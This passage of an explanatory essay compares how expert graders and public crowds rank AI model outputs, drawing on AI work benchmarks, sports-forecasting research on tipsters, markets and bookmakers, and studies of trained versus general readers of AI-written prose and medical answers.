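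The November round included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, and neither met the employee standard on any task.

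An employer who chose between the two models by their index scores would have missed this. The index contains benchmark results, not votes, so it provides no evidence about whether arena voters would have missed it too. The only direct way to find out whether experts and the public rank models differently is to show both groups the same work, and neither Epoch nor OpenAI did this.

Chance can also affect the results of a test of this kind. October's round had 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 30/√11, or about 9 points. A 17-point lead is then just under two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lead would be more secure if the gap varied less between tasks.

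Epoch dropped a simple charting task in October because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Dropping such tasks keeps the test useful for spotting weaknesses, but it makes models look worse at Epoch's work as a whole than they are. Epoch also grades by its own standards. Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered graph after seeing many examples of Epoch's house style, and an office with different tastes might have marked it differently.

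### Why experts agree on facts and argue about reports

If experts can't agree, it is fair to ask why anyone should pay for their opinion. GDPval's professionals agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number H: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement of two graders is

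1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and one half if one grader declares a tie and the other has a preference. Average agreement was 70.8 per cent, though some of that is chance. GPT-5's work won about 39 per cent of the time, so two graders who picked it at random at that rate would agree in 52 per cent of cases, leaving ties aside (0.39² + 0.61²).

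The graduate students who compared chatbot answers for Zheng and colleagues agreed more often, 81 per cent of the time when both picked a winner. The two studies counted ties differently and used very different tasks, but professionals clearly don't always agree more than other people. This is less damaging than it seems, because if only one of two experts checks a false citation, they may disagree, but the one who checked is right.

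Disagreement in single cases also matters less when several people grade the same work. Suppose there is a right verdict, and each grader independently reaches it with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 0.71 gives q = 0.82, and a majority of three such graders is right about 92 per cent of the time. But there may be no single right verdict. One accountant may want a one-page memo and another the full schedules, and neither is mistaken. Hiring more accountants would then only show how many prefer each.

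In the MKA study, by contrast, experts agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent expected by chance. MKA is a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, scans, maps and charts. The professional who wrote each task also wrote a rubric for it, with an average of 71 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5. Singh and colleagues took one model's work on each of 50 tasks and had three experts grade it separately, without knowing which model had produced it. The experts looked at the files and marked each criterion as a pass or a fail. All three gave the same verdict on 99.7 per cent of the criteria.

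Singh and colleagues expected graders to agree almost unanimously, because the criteria require things like a calculated value within a stated tolerance. They also left out the criteria with the lowest weights. A GDPval grader has to decide what matters in a report and then which report is better. An MKA grader only has to check whether the total in a spreadsheet is right, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that the total matters and how much.

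How experts weight the criteria before grading can change the ranking even if the graders never disagree. In this invented example, two experts give the same three criteria slightly different weights.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is correct | Pass | Fail | 5 | 3 |
| Every figure has a source | Fail | Pass | 2 | 2 |
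| The summary fits on one page | Fail | Pass | 2 | 2 |

With the first expert's weights, A earns 5 points out of 9 and beats B, which earns 4. With the second expert's weights, A earns 3 out of 7 and loses. The result could change this way even if every grader agreed on all six verdicts in the table. A second expert in the same profession reviewed each MKA task for realism and accuracy, but measuring agreement about quality would require several experts to write rubrics for the same task without seeing one another's.

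The 99.8 per cent figure still supports the case for expert review. A rubric can list errors such as a wrong dose or a citation that doesn't support its claim, and experts who have the files in front of them hardly ever disagree about such items. They do disagree about which report is better overall, but the public's opinion also deserves more weight on that question.

### The price of an expert opinion

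Arena's voters are unpaid, whereas a first review in GDPval cost about $86 in the grader's time. If all 1,980 comparisons for a model took as long as a first review, they would require about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. That figure could be too high, since graders presumably get faster when they see a task again. But it could also be too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost from median wages, and people with 14 years' experience usually earn more. A new model may also be out of date before graders finish a second round.

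Both companies therefore trained or instructed an AI model to do the grading. OpenAI's grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, close to the 71 per cent rate at which experts agreed with one another, but it did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. Google DeepMind used an OpenAI model to avoid favouring Gemini, and it agreed with experts on 96.2 per cent of MKA's criteria. However, it passed 7 per cent of the items that a majority of the experts had failed, so it was too lenient about some of the errors that matter most here.

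Expert review is expensive, so samples are small. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each occupation, so anyone who uses it to name the best model for pharmacists is relying on only five tasks. Even with MKA's 200 tasks, first place is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 73.3 per cent of the weighted criteria and Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9 per cent, a gap of 1.4 points, while each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The closer the models are, the more judgements a reliable ranking needs.

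With so few tasks, the organiser's choice of tasks matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the 206 GDPx tasks, although Epoch's staff had put the same model 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

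The organiser also decides who is an expert. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the people who applied to write GDPval tasks, after interviews, background checks and a quiz. Google DeepMind asked for five years' experience. LMSYS called graduate students with a search engine experts. Formal requirements like OpenAI's are easy to defend, but people who meet them don't always have the relevant knowledge. When an Antidote prompt asked for small towns near Latham, in upstate New York, one model listed five towns with five restaurants each. Surge's rater lived nearby and so could see that most of the restaurants did not exist.

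## What sports forecasting shows about crowds, markets and pundits

It is hard to tell whether experts or crowds are better at judging AI answers, because whoever decides which answer was really better is either an expert or a member of the public. Sports forecasts don't need such a judge. If a newspaper columnist and ten thousand fans disagree about who will win Saturday's match, their forecasts can be checked against the final score.

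Sport also produces a huge number of forecasts. *Issues in Sports Forecasting* (Stekler, Sendor and Verlander, 2009) surveys research on horse racing and several team sports, including an analysis of 31,000 predictions of American football games. It points out that researchers have so much real betting to study that they don't need to rely on small laboratory experiments.

Tipsters and pundits usually just name the result they expect. Bookmakers offer odds, which imply a probability. At decimal odds of 2.50, a winning £1 bet returns £2.50 including the stake, so the bet breaks even if it wins 40 per cent of the time (1/2.50). Bookmakers keep their odds slightly low to make a profit. Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, found that the odds in two seasons of English Premier League football implied average chances of 46 per cent for a home win, 25 per cent for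 a draw and 32 per cent for an away win. These add up to 103 per cent, and the extra 3 points are the bookmakers' margin.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract costs 60p and pays £1 if Bayern Munich win. A trader who thinks Bayern have a 70 per cent chance expects to gain 10p per contract, so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50 per cent has a reason to sell. The price therefore acts as a forecast, and confident traders can move it further by trading more.

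### Newspaper tipsters against markets and bookmakers

*Sports forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) compared a prediction market, a bookmaker's odds and newspaper tipsters over three seasons of Germany's top football league. The study had forecasts from both the market and the bookmaker for 837 matches, and from all three sources for 678. Kendall's blog post about the study gives the results for those 678 matches.

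| Method | Correct results | Return on bets, before any fee |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 54.28% | +16.20% |
| Bookmaker's odds | 53.69% | +13.49% |
| Always picking the home team | 50.88% | +12.44% |
| Tipsters | 42.63% | −0.19% |
| Picking at random | 37.98% | not given |

The market predicted 368 results correctly and the odds 364, which is practically a tie. The tipsters got 289 right, 56 fewer than they would have by picking the home team every time. The returns look high only because they exclude the bookmaker's fee. Germany's state-owned bookmaker charged 25 per cent, and Spann and Skiera found that nobody could have made a steady profit after paying it.

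The tipsters did worst when they disagreed with the other sources. All three sources agreed on 380 matches and were right in 217 of them, or 57 per cent. In the other 298 matches, where at least one source differed, the market was right in 151 and the tipsters in only 72. Agreement was therefore a useful sign that a forecast was right, though part of the reason must be that the sources agree about the most one-sided matches, which are easier to predict.

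A 2000 study by Forrest and Simmons, as summarised by Reade and colleagues, found that British newspaper tipsters beat random guessing but were right less often than someone who always picked a home win. The tipsters overlooked information that was easy to find and seemed to rely mostly on one another's forecasts. Such copying breaks the jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently, so a majority of these tipsters would be little more accurate than a single tipster. Five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne did somewhat better. According to *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, most passed simple tests of accuracy, but only two seemed to have useful information of their own.

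The German result is a tie between a crowd of traders and professional bookmakers, with the newspapers' tipsters well behind both. Football bookmakers in this period set their odds at the start of the week and did not change them, as Stekler and colleagues explain, so the odds recorded the bookmakers' own opinion. Because bookmakers are experts too, the result does not show that crowds beat experts in general.

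Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, in *Odd-setters as forecasters*, tested bookmakers on nearly 10,000 English matches. Their statistical model included many variables that affect results, but it did not beat the published odds. The odds also became more accurate over the five years of the study, which Reade and colleagues attribute to growing commercial pressure. Bookmakers lose money when they misjudge a match, while columnists can still fill a column with a wrong tip, which may even make better reading if it is bold.

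### How much better are markets?

Markets usually forecast best in these comparisons, but often not by much. Stekler and colleagues report on nearly 18,000 forecasts of American football games by sports commentators in the 2000 and 2001 seasons. The commentators and a set of statistical systems each picked the winner 62 per cent of the time. The betting market was right 66 per cent of the time, a difference of about ten games in a season of about 250. Between 1994 and 2000, the sports editor of the *New York Times* was right 60 per cent of the time, and a formula based on teams' past results did about as well as always picking the home team.

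People who bet on American football mostly bet on whether the favourite will win by more than a certain margin, called the point spread. If the spread is 7 points and the favourite wins by 3, people who backed the underdog win their bets. Bettors risk $11 to win $10, so they must be right in 11 cases out of 21, or 52.4 per cent, to break even. *Sports Forecasting*, an earlier draft of the same survey, gives the same threshold. Against the spread, commentators and statistical systems were both right about 50 per cent of the time, so their followers would have lost money.

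Horse-racing experts came closer to matching the market. In one study in the survey, professional handicappers named the winner in 28.7 per cent of races, and the favourite won 29.4 per cent. Bettors on American races made the public's best-known error, putting too much money on outsiders and too little on favourites. Official and newspaper handicappers showed more of this bias than the public did.

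Brown and Yang (2019), in *The wisdom of large and small crowds*, write that prediction markets have outperformed both experts and polls in many settings, but there are exceptions. *On the Forecast Accuracy of Sports Prediction Markets* describes two earlier studies with opposite results. In one, the markets beat random picks, and in the other they were hardly better than chance. The second study found no single factor that explained when markets did well. In college basketball, picking the higher-seeded tournament team was slightly more accurate than following the betting market.

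Betting markets respond quickly when something obvious changes. The pandemic kept crowds out of football stadiums, and crowds are probably one reason home teams win more often. Whelan and Hegarty (2023), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, studied the top leagues of England, Spain, Italy and Germany and found that betting prices soon reflected a large drop in home advantage.

### Amateurs who beat the bookmakers' prices

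The best evidence on an unpaid crowd comes from Oddsportal, a website that compares bookmakers' odds and lets its users post tips. It ranks users by the return their tips would have earned, but gives no prizes. For *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, Brown and Reade (2018) collected every tip that 4,995 randomly chosen users posted between January 2012 and January 2017, a total of 1.79 million tips on 231,842 events.

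Brown and Reade wanted to know whether the tips added anything to the odds. They took one possible outcome of each bet, such as a home win, and fitted this equation to 310,127 of them:

chance of winning = a + b × (chance implied by the odds) + c × (1 if most tipsters picked it, otherwise 0)

If the tips added nothing, c would be zero. The estimate was 0.0161, so of two teams with the same odds, the one that most tipsters had picked was 1.6 percentage points more likely to win. That small edge was just enough to make money in a market with low fees. Betting on all 310,127 outcomes would have lost 2.278 per cent, while following the majority whenever an event had at least two tips would have earned 1.317 per cent on 68,339 bets. Returns on single bets have a standard deviation of about 99 percentage points, but the average over so many bets has a standard error of only about 0.4 points (99.45/√68,339).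 The profit is more than three standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Brown and Reade then tried to improve the crowd by removing its weaker members. When they followed only tipsters whose past returns were above the median for the event, the profit fell slightly, to 1.117 per cent. When they followed only the more experienced tipsters, it was 0.824 per cent. Neither result was significantly different, statistically, from the full crowd's.

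Past returns are a poor guide to skill, so this result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. The users in the sample posted about 360 tips each on average. If the return on a single bet has a standard deviation of about 100 points, the average return over 360 bets has a standard error of about 5 points, several times larger than the edge anyone was looking for. The users with the best returns were therefore largely the luckiest. Selecting users also shrank an already small crowd, since the average event had only about three tips. Everyone in the sample was an amateur who had chosen to post tips, so the study didn't compare trained people with untrained ones.

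Brown and Reade suggest that ranking tipsters may improve the crowd's forecast. Users can't climb the table by repeating what everyone knows, so they have a reason to bet on their own hunches. This makes individual tips worse but can make the combined forecast better, because fewer tips repeat the same public information. The site also lets users see earlier tips before they post their own, a design flaw that may weaken the combined forecast. Brown and Reade think the crowd's tips might have earned more if users had posted them without seeing anyone else's.

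An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem shows how differences of opinion help a crowd. When people guess a number,

(crowd's average − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − average of (each guess − crowd's average)²

Suppose three fans predict that a club will finish 2nd, 5th and 11th, and it finishes 8th. Their average prediction is 6th, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 9 and 9, which average 18. The difference of 14 is the average squared distance of the guesses from 6th. Now suppose three better-informed fans predict 5th, 6th and 7th. Their squared errors average only 4.7, but their average prediction is still 6th, so the crowd's squared error is still 4. Averaging helps this group less because all three fans place the club too high, so their errors don't cancel out.

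The identity holds for any guesses, so a crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but the crowd can still be far from the truth or less accurate than its best member. In *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, Allen and Webber (2025) used a game to collect predictions of the final Premier League table in two consecutive seasons and compared them with predictions by pundits, blogs and the betting odds. Their results made them doubt the wisdom of crowds. The quantities in the identity also changed from one season to the next, so a crowd that does well one year may not do well the year after.

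### When the more accurate forecaster loses money

Former footballers have a better record than newspaper tipsters. In *Expert performance and crowd wisdom*, Butler, Butler and Eakins (2020) compared them with fans over three Premier League seasons. They used nearly 3,500 score predictions by nine broadcasters' pundits, all former players, and 32 million by users of Superbru, an online game (*Do football pundits know their Arsenal from their elbow?*, Irish Examiner). The pundits did better than the average fan, mainly because they were better at predicting draws. About a quarter of matches are draws, but fans pick them much less often than that, perhaps because, as the three economists suggest, a draw isn't much fun.

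Butler and colleagues found partial support for the view that the whole crowd's combined forecast was the most precise. Yet following the pundits would have made a profit, while following the crowd would have made a loss.

Both can be true, because a bet's return depends on the odds as well as on how often it wins. In the invented match below, the bookmaker has set odds that understate the chance of a draw.

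| Bet | True chance | Odds | Average result of a £1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 45% | 2.10 | 5.5p loss |
| Draw | 30% | 3.70 | 11p profit |
| Away win | 25% | 3.50 | 12.5p loss |

Over a hundred such matches, a fan who always picks the home team is right about 45 times and loses about £5.50, while a pundit who always picks the draw is right only about 30 times but makes about £11. Real pundits' draw predictions seem to have been profitable too. In *Pundit Consensus Forecasts* (2017), a blogger analysed Mark Lawrenson's predictions for the BBC and Paul Merson's for Sky across 1,101 matches. Betting on either pundit's predictions would have returned a profit of about 8 per cent, and betting only on their draw predictions about 20 per cent. When the two agreed, the profit rose to 12 per cent, again because of the draws.

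Accuracy measures how often a forecaster is right, while betting profit shows whether the forecaster knows something the odds don't reflect. A person who can consult only one forecaster should probably choose the most accurate. Someone who already has the odds or the crowd's opinion gains more from a forecaster who is right when the odds or the crowd are wrong, even if that forecaster is less accurate overall.

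Reade and colleagues tested this directly on 760 Premier League matches. They had score predictions from Lawrenson, Merson and 200 Superbru users, the odds of 51 bookmakers, and a statistical model of how many goals each team would score. They checked whether each set of forecasts could explain the errors left by another. The bookmakers' odds and the Superbru users' combined picks added little to the model's probabilities. Lawrenson's picks added more, because a score he chose was more likely to happen than the model implied. Merson's picks added less than Lawrenson's, and the evidence for them was borderline. The best forecast would therefore have combined the model with one expert's opinion.

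The ranking of the forecasters also depended on how Reade and colleagues awarded points. The BBC's game gives 10 points for a correct result alone and 40 for the exact score, while Sky's gives 2 and 5. If forecaster A gets 200 results right, including 30 exact scores, and forecaster B gets 180 right, including 40 exact scores, B wins by 3,000 points to 2,900 under the BBC's rule, but A wins by 490 to 480 under Sky's. In the real data, Lawrenson beat Merson under both rules, but Lawrenson ranked higher under the BBC's rule than under Sky's, and Merson ranked higher under Sky's than under the BBC's. Each pundit may have learned to predict for the scoring rule of his own game.

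The same knowledge can even lead to contradictory predictions. The most common score in football is 1–1 (about 11 per cent of matches), but the most common result is a home win (about 48 per cent), because home wins are divided among 1–0, 2–0, 2–1 and many other scores. A model that predicts the most likely score will often predict a draw in a match where it gives a home win the highest probability. Nobody predicts exact scores very well. When the model picked the most likely score, it was right in 43 of 380 matches in the first season and 40 in the second, and bets on exact scores lost heavily for almost every forecaster.

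### Fans who kept choosing the favourite

Fans' accuracy can also depend on the form of the question. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which American football fans bet more than $20,000 against point spreads. The spreads were unfair to favourites. For example, a favourite likely to win by 6 points might have to win by more than 9 for a bet on it to win, so the sensible choice was the underdog.

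The fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew that the spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues think the fans may have drawn the wrong lessons from their results. Someone who credits instinct for every win and blames bad luck for every loss will trust instinct more by the end of a season.

When the fans had to estimate the difference in points instead, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. They evidently knew enough about football to see that a favourite would win by 6. They went wrong when they had to choose a side, because it is easy to tell which team is better, and that answer comes to mind before anyone has thought about the spread. Since most fans made the same mistake, adding more fans would not have helped.

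Of these studies, this one is the most like a battle in an arena. An arena voter has to judge which of two answers is better. That is harder than noticing which one makes the better first impression, and a long, confident answer could attract votes just as a strong team attracted bets. The football results don't show that this happens in arenas, or even which way another crowd would lean, since racegoers bet too much on outsiders while these fans chose favourites too often. But the experiment does show that a crowd of interested people with money at stake can keep making the same mistake for months.

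It also suggests that an arena could ask voters how many claims in each answer are false, or how much of each answer they would have to rewrite, and work out the winner from their estimates. This would help voters who know enough to answer but don't stop to think, though not those who can't count the mistakes because, for example, they don't know the right dose of a drug.

### An arena vote has no final score

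A football result doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, so it can show that a million fans were wrong. In an AI arena, votes determine the result. The football equivalent would be a league where spectators voted after each match on which team had played better, and the team with more votes got the points. Bookmakers could learn to forecast that league very well without knowing which teams score more goals. Similarly, a prediction market on which model will lead an arena next month would pay out based on votes, so even a perfect price would forecast popularity rather than quality.

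Without results, voters can't learn from their mistakes. An Oddsportal user who keeps backing the wrong teams sees their return fall, while an arena visitor who prefers a false answer learns only which company's model wrote it. Feedback doesn't always correct a bias, as the experiment by Simmons and colleagues shows, but bettors could hardly have adjusted to empty stadiums without it.

Evidence from forecasting weakens the objection that arenas don't pay their voters. Brown and Reade cite a 2004 study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in which markets using play money forecast as well as markets using real money, and the tipsters they studied competed only for the respect of other users. But those tipsters had a public record that rose and fell with their results, while arenas don't rank their voters.

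An arena would find it hard to keep such a record. It could score voters on prompts with a checkable answer, such as code that either runs or crashes, and give more weight to people who do well. But most visitors cast only a few votes, and even 360 tips are too few to judge an Oddsportal user's skill reliably. The arena would do better to score large groups of voters, such as everyone who spends more than two minutes on an answer.

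Markets also give more weight to people who feel certain. Suppose ten people bet on a match and only one knows that the home team's goalkeeper is injured. That person can keep betting against the home team while the odds are attractive, and so may move the price more than the other nine. In an arena, a pharmacologist who spots a fatal dose has one vote, the same as someone who preferred the formatting. Visitors who aren't sure can press "tie" or leave without voting, and many may do so, since most conversations don't end in a vote. This leaves more of the decision to people with strong opinions. But those who are confident and wrong can vote again at once, without the losses that would leave them less to bet with in a market.

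Arenas have one clear advantage over many sports crowds because their voters can't copy one another the way newspaper tipsters seem to. Hiding the models' names probably also helps. Brown and Reade mention a study in which experts forecast better than laypeople, partly because the laypeople relied on which names they recognised.

### Predicting a match and checking an answer

The tipsters' poor record doesn't count directly against expert review, because tipsters predict future events, while reviewers assess finished work. If a home win is the most likely result but has only a 45 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster will be wrong more than half the time. The German prediction market was the most accurate source in its study and still got nearly 46 per cent of results wrong. A reviewer checking whether a letter gives the dose in the current guideline, by contrast, can look up the answer.

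Extra time also affects forecasters and reviewers differently. Singleton, Reade and Brown studied 150 fans who predicted all 380 matches of a Premier League season and could revise each prediction until kickoff. The revisions made their predictions worse, apparently because the fans changed the number of goals too much. Thinking again about a match doesn't reveal how it will end, but a reviewer who spends ten more minutes on a legal memo can open the cited case and check what the court decided.

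Some expert judgements are predictions, however. A doctor who prefers one of two treatment plans is predicting which will work better for the patient, and a consultant who prefers one of two reports may be guessing what the client will like. In these cases the tipsters' record is a reason for caution, and the bookmakers' record suggests that experts do better when they have something to lose by being wrong. Asking about cases that are already over, as Surge AI does on its Antidote leaderboard, also helps, because the rater has nothing to predict.

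## Whether experts and the public rank the same outputs differently

To compare experts with the public fairly, researchers need both groups to judge the same answers. Few studies have done this, and most of those compared AI with human writers or doctors rather than one model with another. The two groups agree on some kinds of work and make opposite judgments on others.

### Trained writers and general readers

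The clearest case of experts and the public ranking outputs in opposite order comes from literary prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. Judges saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose the better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. The 516 general readers were college graduates recruited online.

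Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of readers choosing an AI passage by the odds of their choosing a human one. A ratio below 1 favours the human writers. Since every vote for one passage is a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, it equals

[p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means odds of 0.36 to 1 (the square root of 0.13), so the AI wins in 27 per cent of pairs. The table lists each ratio with its share of AI wins.

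| AI passages | Question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Which is better written? | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted | Which is closer to the author's style? | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned | Which is better written? | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned | Which is closer to the author's style? | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models had only the instructions to work from, trained readers thought the human passages were better written, while general readers preferred the AI's. Converted to the arena scale, these preferences would put AI about 180 points behind the human writers among trained readers and about 50 points ahead among general readers. The margin of error puts the general readers' share of votes for AI between 55 and 59 per cent, so a larger crowd wouldn't have changed the order. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty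 and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI text.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another about particular pairs. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means the judges always agree. So the general readers preferred AI only slightly as a group, and their individual tastes varied widely, but an arena with enough votes would still produce a firm ranking from that slight preference.

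Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, making a separate version for each author. Both groups preferred the new passages to the human ones, general readers by a wider margin. An AI-writing detector had flagged 97 per cent of the earlier AI passages but flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers had disliked the earlier passages more when the detector scored them as more machine-like, while the score made little difference to general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between the score and trained readers' dislike. The groups had therefore differed partly because trained readers noticed and disliked the habits of chatbot prose, and their preferences were much closer once those habits were gone.

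The trained readers were judging their colleagues' work, and people from similar programmes may share ideas about good prose. Loyalty alone can't explain the result, though, since the same readers later preferred the fine-tuned AI. They also earned far more than the general readers ($75 for ten comparisons of quality, against about $15 an hour), so they may have read more closely. But everyone had to write two or three sentences defending each choice, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the general readers' preference.

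### Errors that anyone could have caught

An older experiment shows the groups disagreeing for a different reason. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested judges on answers with planted mistakes. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, grammar and number of false statements. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, 377 workers covered all 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 also acted as a judge. The table gives the Elo scores of five versions.

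| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

These scores imply that experts would prefer the correct answer to the one with major errors 83 per cent of the time, but the crowd would do so only 59 per cent of the time. The crowd ranked the answer with major errors above the half-length correct answer, while the experts ranked it below. The experts' ranking is less certain than the crowd's because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, which gives each of their scores a standard error of roughly 60 points. The 270-point gap between the experts' highest-scoring answer and the one with major errors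 is too large to be due to chance, but the 137-point gap between the short correct answer and the one with major errors might be.

Most of the difference between the experts and the crowd was probably due to care, because the task required no special knowledge. One of the planted answers recommends ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress, along with "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had removed the questions on mathematics and programming, and their experts were simply people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds, and they had a reason to hurry because they were paid by the task.

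Asking the crowd directly about accuracy made little difference. In a second round, judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave 963 to the short correct answers and 955 to the short answers with major errors, so a correct answer would win 51 per cent of the time. The idea from the football experiment of asking arena voters to count errors therefore looks less promising, because a voter who hasn't read an answer closely can't estimate how much of it is false.

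The GPT-4 column is mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 separated true answers from false ones more sharply than either group of people did, but it was judging text it had written itself, and it ranked answers with bad grammar below answers with major errors. There were already doubts about crowd judges in 2021, when Clark and colleagues found that untrained people couldn't tell machine-written text from human writing and explained their guesses more often by the text's form than by its content.

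### Where patients and doctors agree

Experts and the public have both rated chatbots as more empathetic than doctors. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combined studies of how people rate chatbots' and doctors' replies to patients. The chatbots scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy, whether the raters were patients, clinicians or third parties. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, for example, medical specialists rated ChatGPT's answers 4.49 for empathy and those of a panel of human experts 3.07. They also rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct and more useful. The online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* likewise rated a chatbot's answers above those of physicians for both empathy and quality. People don't need medical training to recognize warmth in an answer, so it isn't surprising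 that both groups favored the chatbots.

Judges with different amounts of training can also agree when the chatbot is clearly worse. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about drug treatment. The beginner preferred the physicians' answer 69 times, the advanced evaluator 68 times and the expert all 70 times. But they differed widely on how many answers contained a factual error.

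| Answers with a factual error, out of 70 | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 32 | 23 | 39 |

The gap in quality between the chatbot and the physicians was so large that any of these evaluators could miss many of the errors and still rank the two correctly. The choice of evaluator would matter more to a hospital that wanted to know how often the chatbot was wrong, because one evaluator put the error rate at 33 per cent and another at 56 per cent. Even the physicians' error count tripled when the expert did the checking.

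When models are similar in strength, experts may see differences that the public does not. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 30 medical questions from a public forum and collected one answer each from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers highest in accuracy and completeness and lowest in potential harm. The laypeople liked all three models about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand.

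The physicians' ratings put the models in a clear order, but the laypeople's ratings largely did not. In an arena, votes from people like these would bring the models' scores closer together, so a more pleasant style could decide the ranking. But the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy, completeness and harm, while laypeople rated trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three answers can be equally easy to read and still differ in accuracy. Claude's answers were also limited to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, which may have lowered the physicians' ratings for completeness.

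### Arenas for specialists

Some researchers keep the arena format but restrict who can vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for clinicians that checks American users against a professional register. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led the published table with 1128 points, followed by GPT-4o with 1103. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had only 981. Because there are so few votes, most margins of error are between 30 and 60 points. The top two models also change places when Wu and colleagues adjust for style.

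Wu and colleagues say that ordinary arena voters typically spend a few seconds on a choice, while their clinicians took two and a half minutes on average. But half of the clinicians took 55 seconds or less. The median length was 4,386 characters for the preferred answers and 3,804 for the others, so a typical pair runs to about 1,300 words, which takes about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Only about one vote in ten took that long, so most of the clinicians must have skimmed, and very few can have looked anything up.

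The clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons praised an answer's depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The paper's abstract says that clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than accuracy. This is true of depth and clarity combined, but they cited accuracy more often than clarity alone. The depth they praised was sometimes medically useful. One clinician preferred an answer because it covered what to do if the patient had psoriasis. Others noticed a reference that didn't exist, or an invented structure in an image of brain tissue that most laypeople would have accepted. Expert votes therefore draw on expert knowledge, but only on what comes to mind in a minute or so. An expert review would have required every clinician to check for false references.

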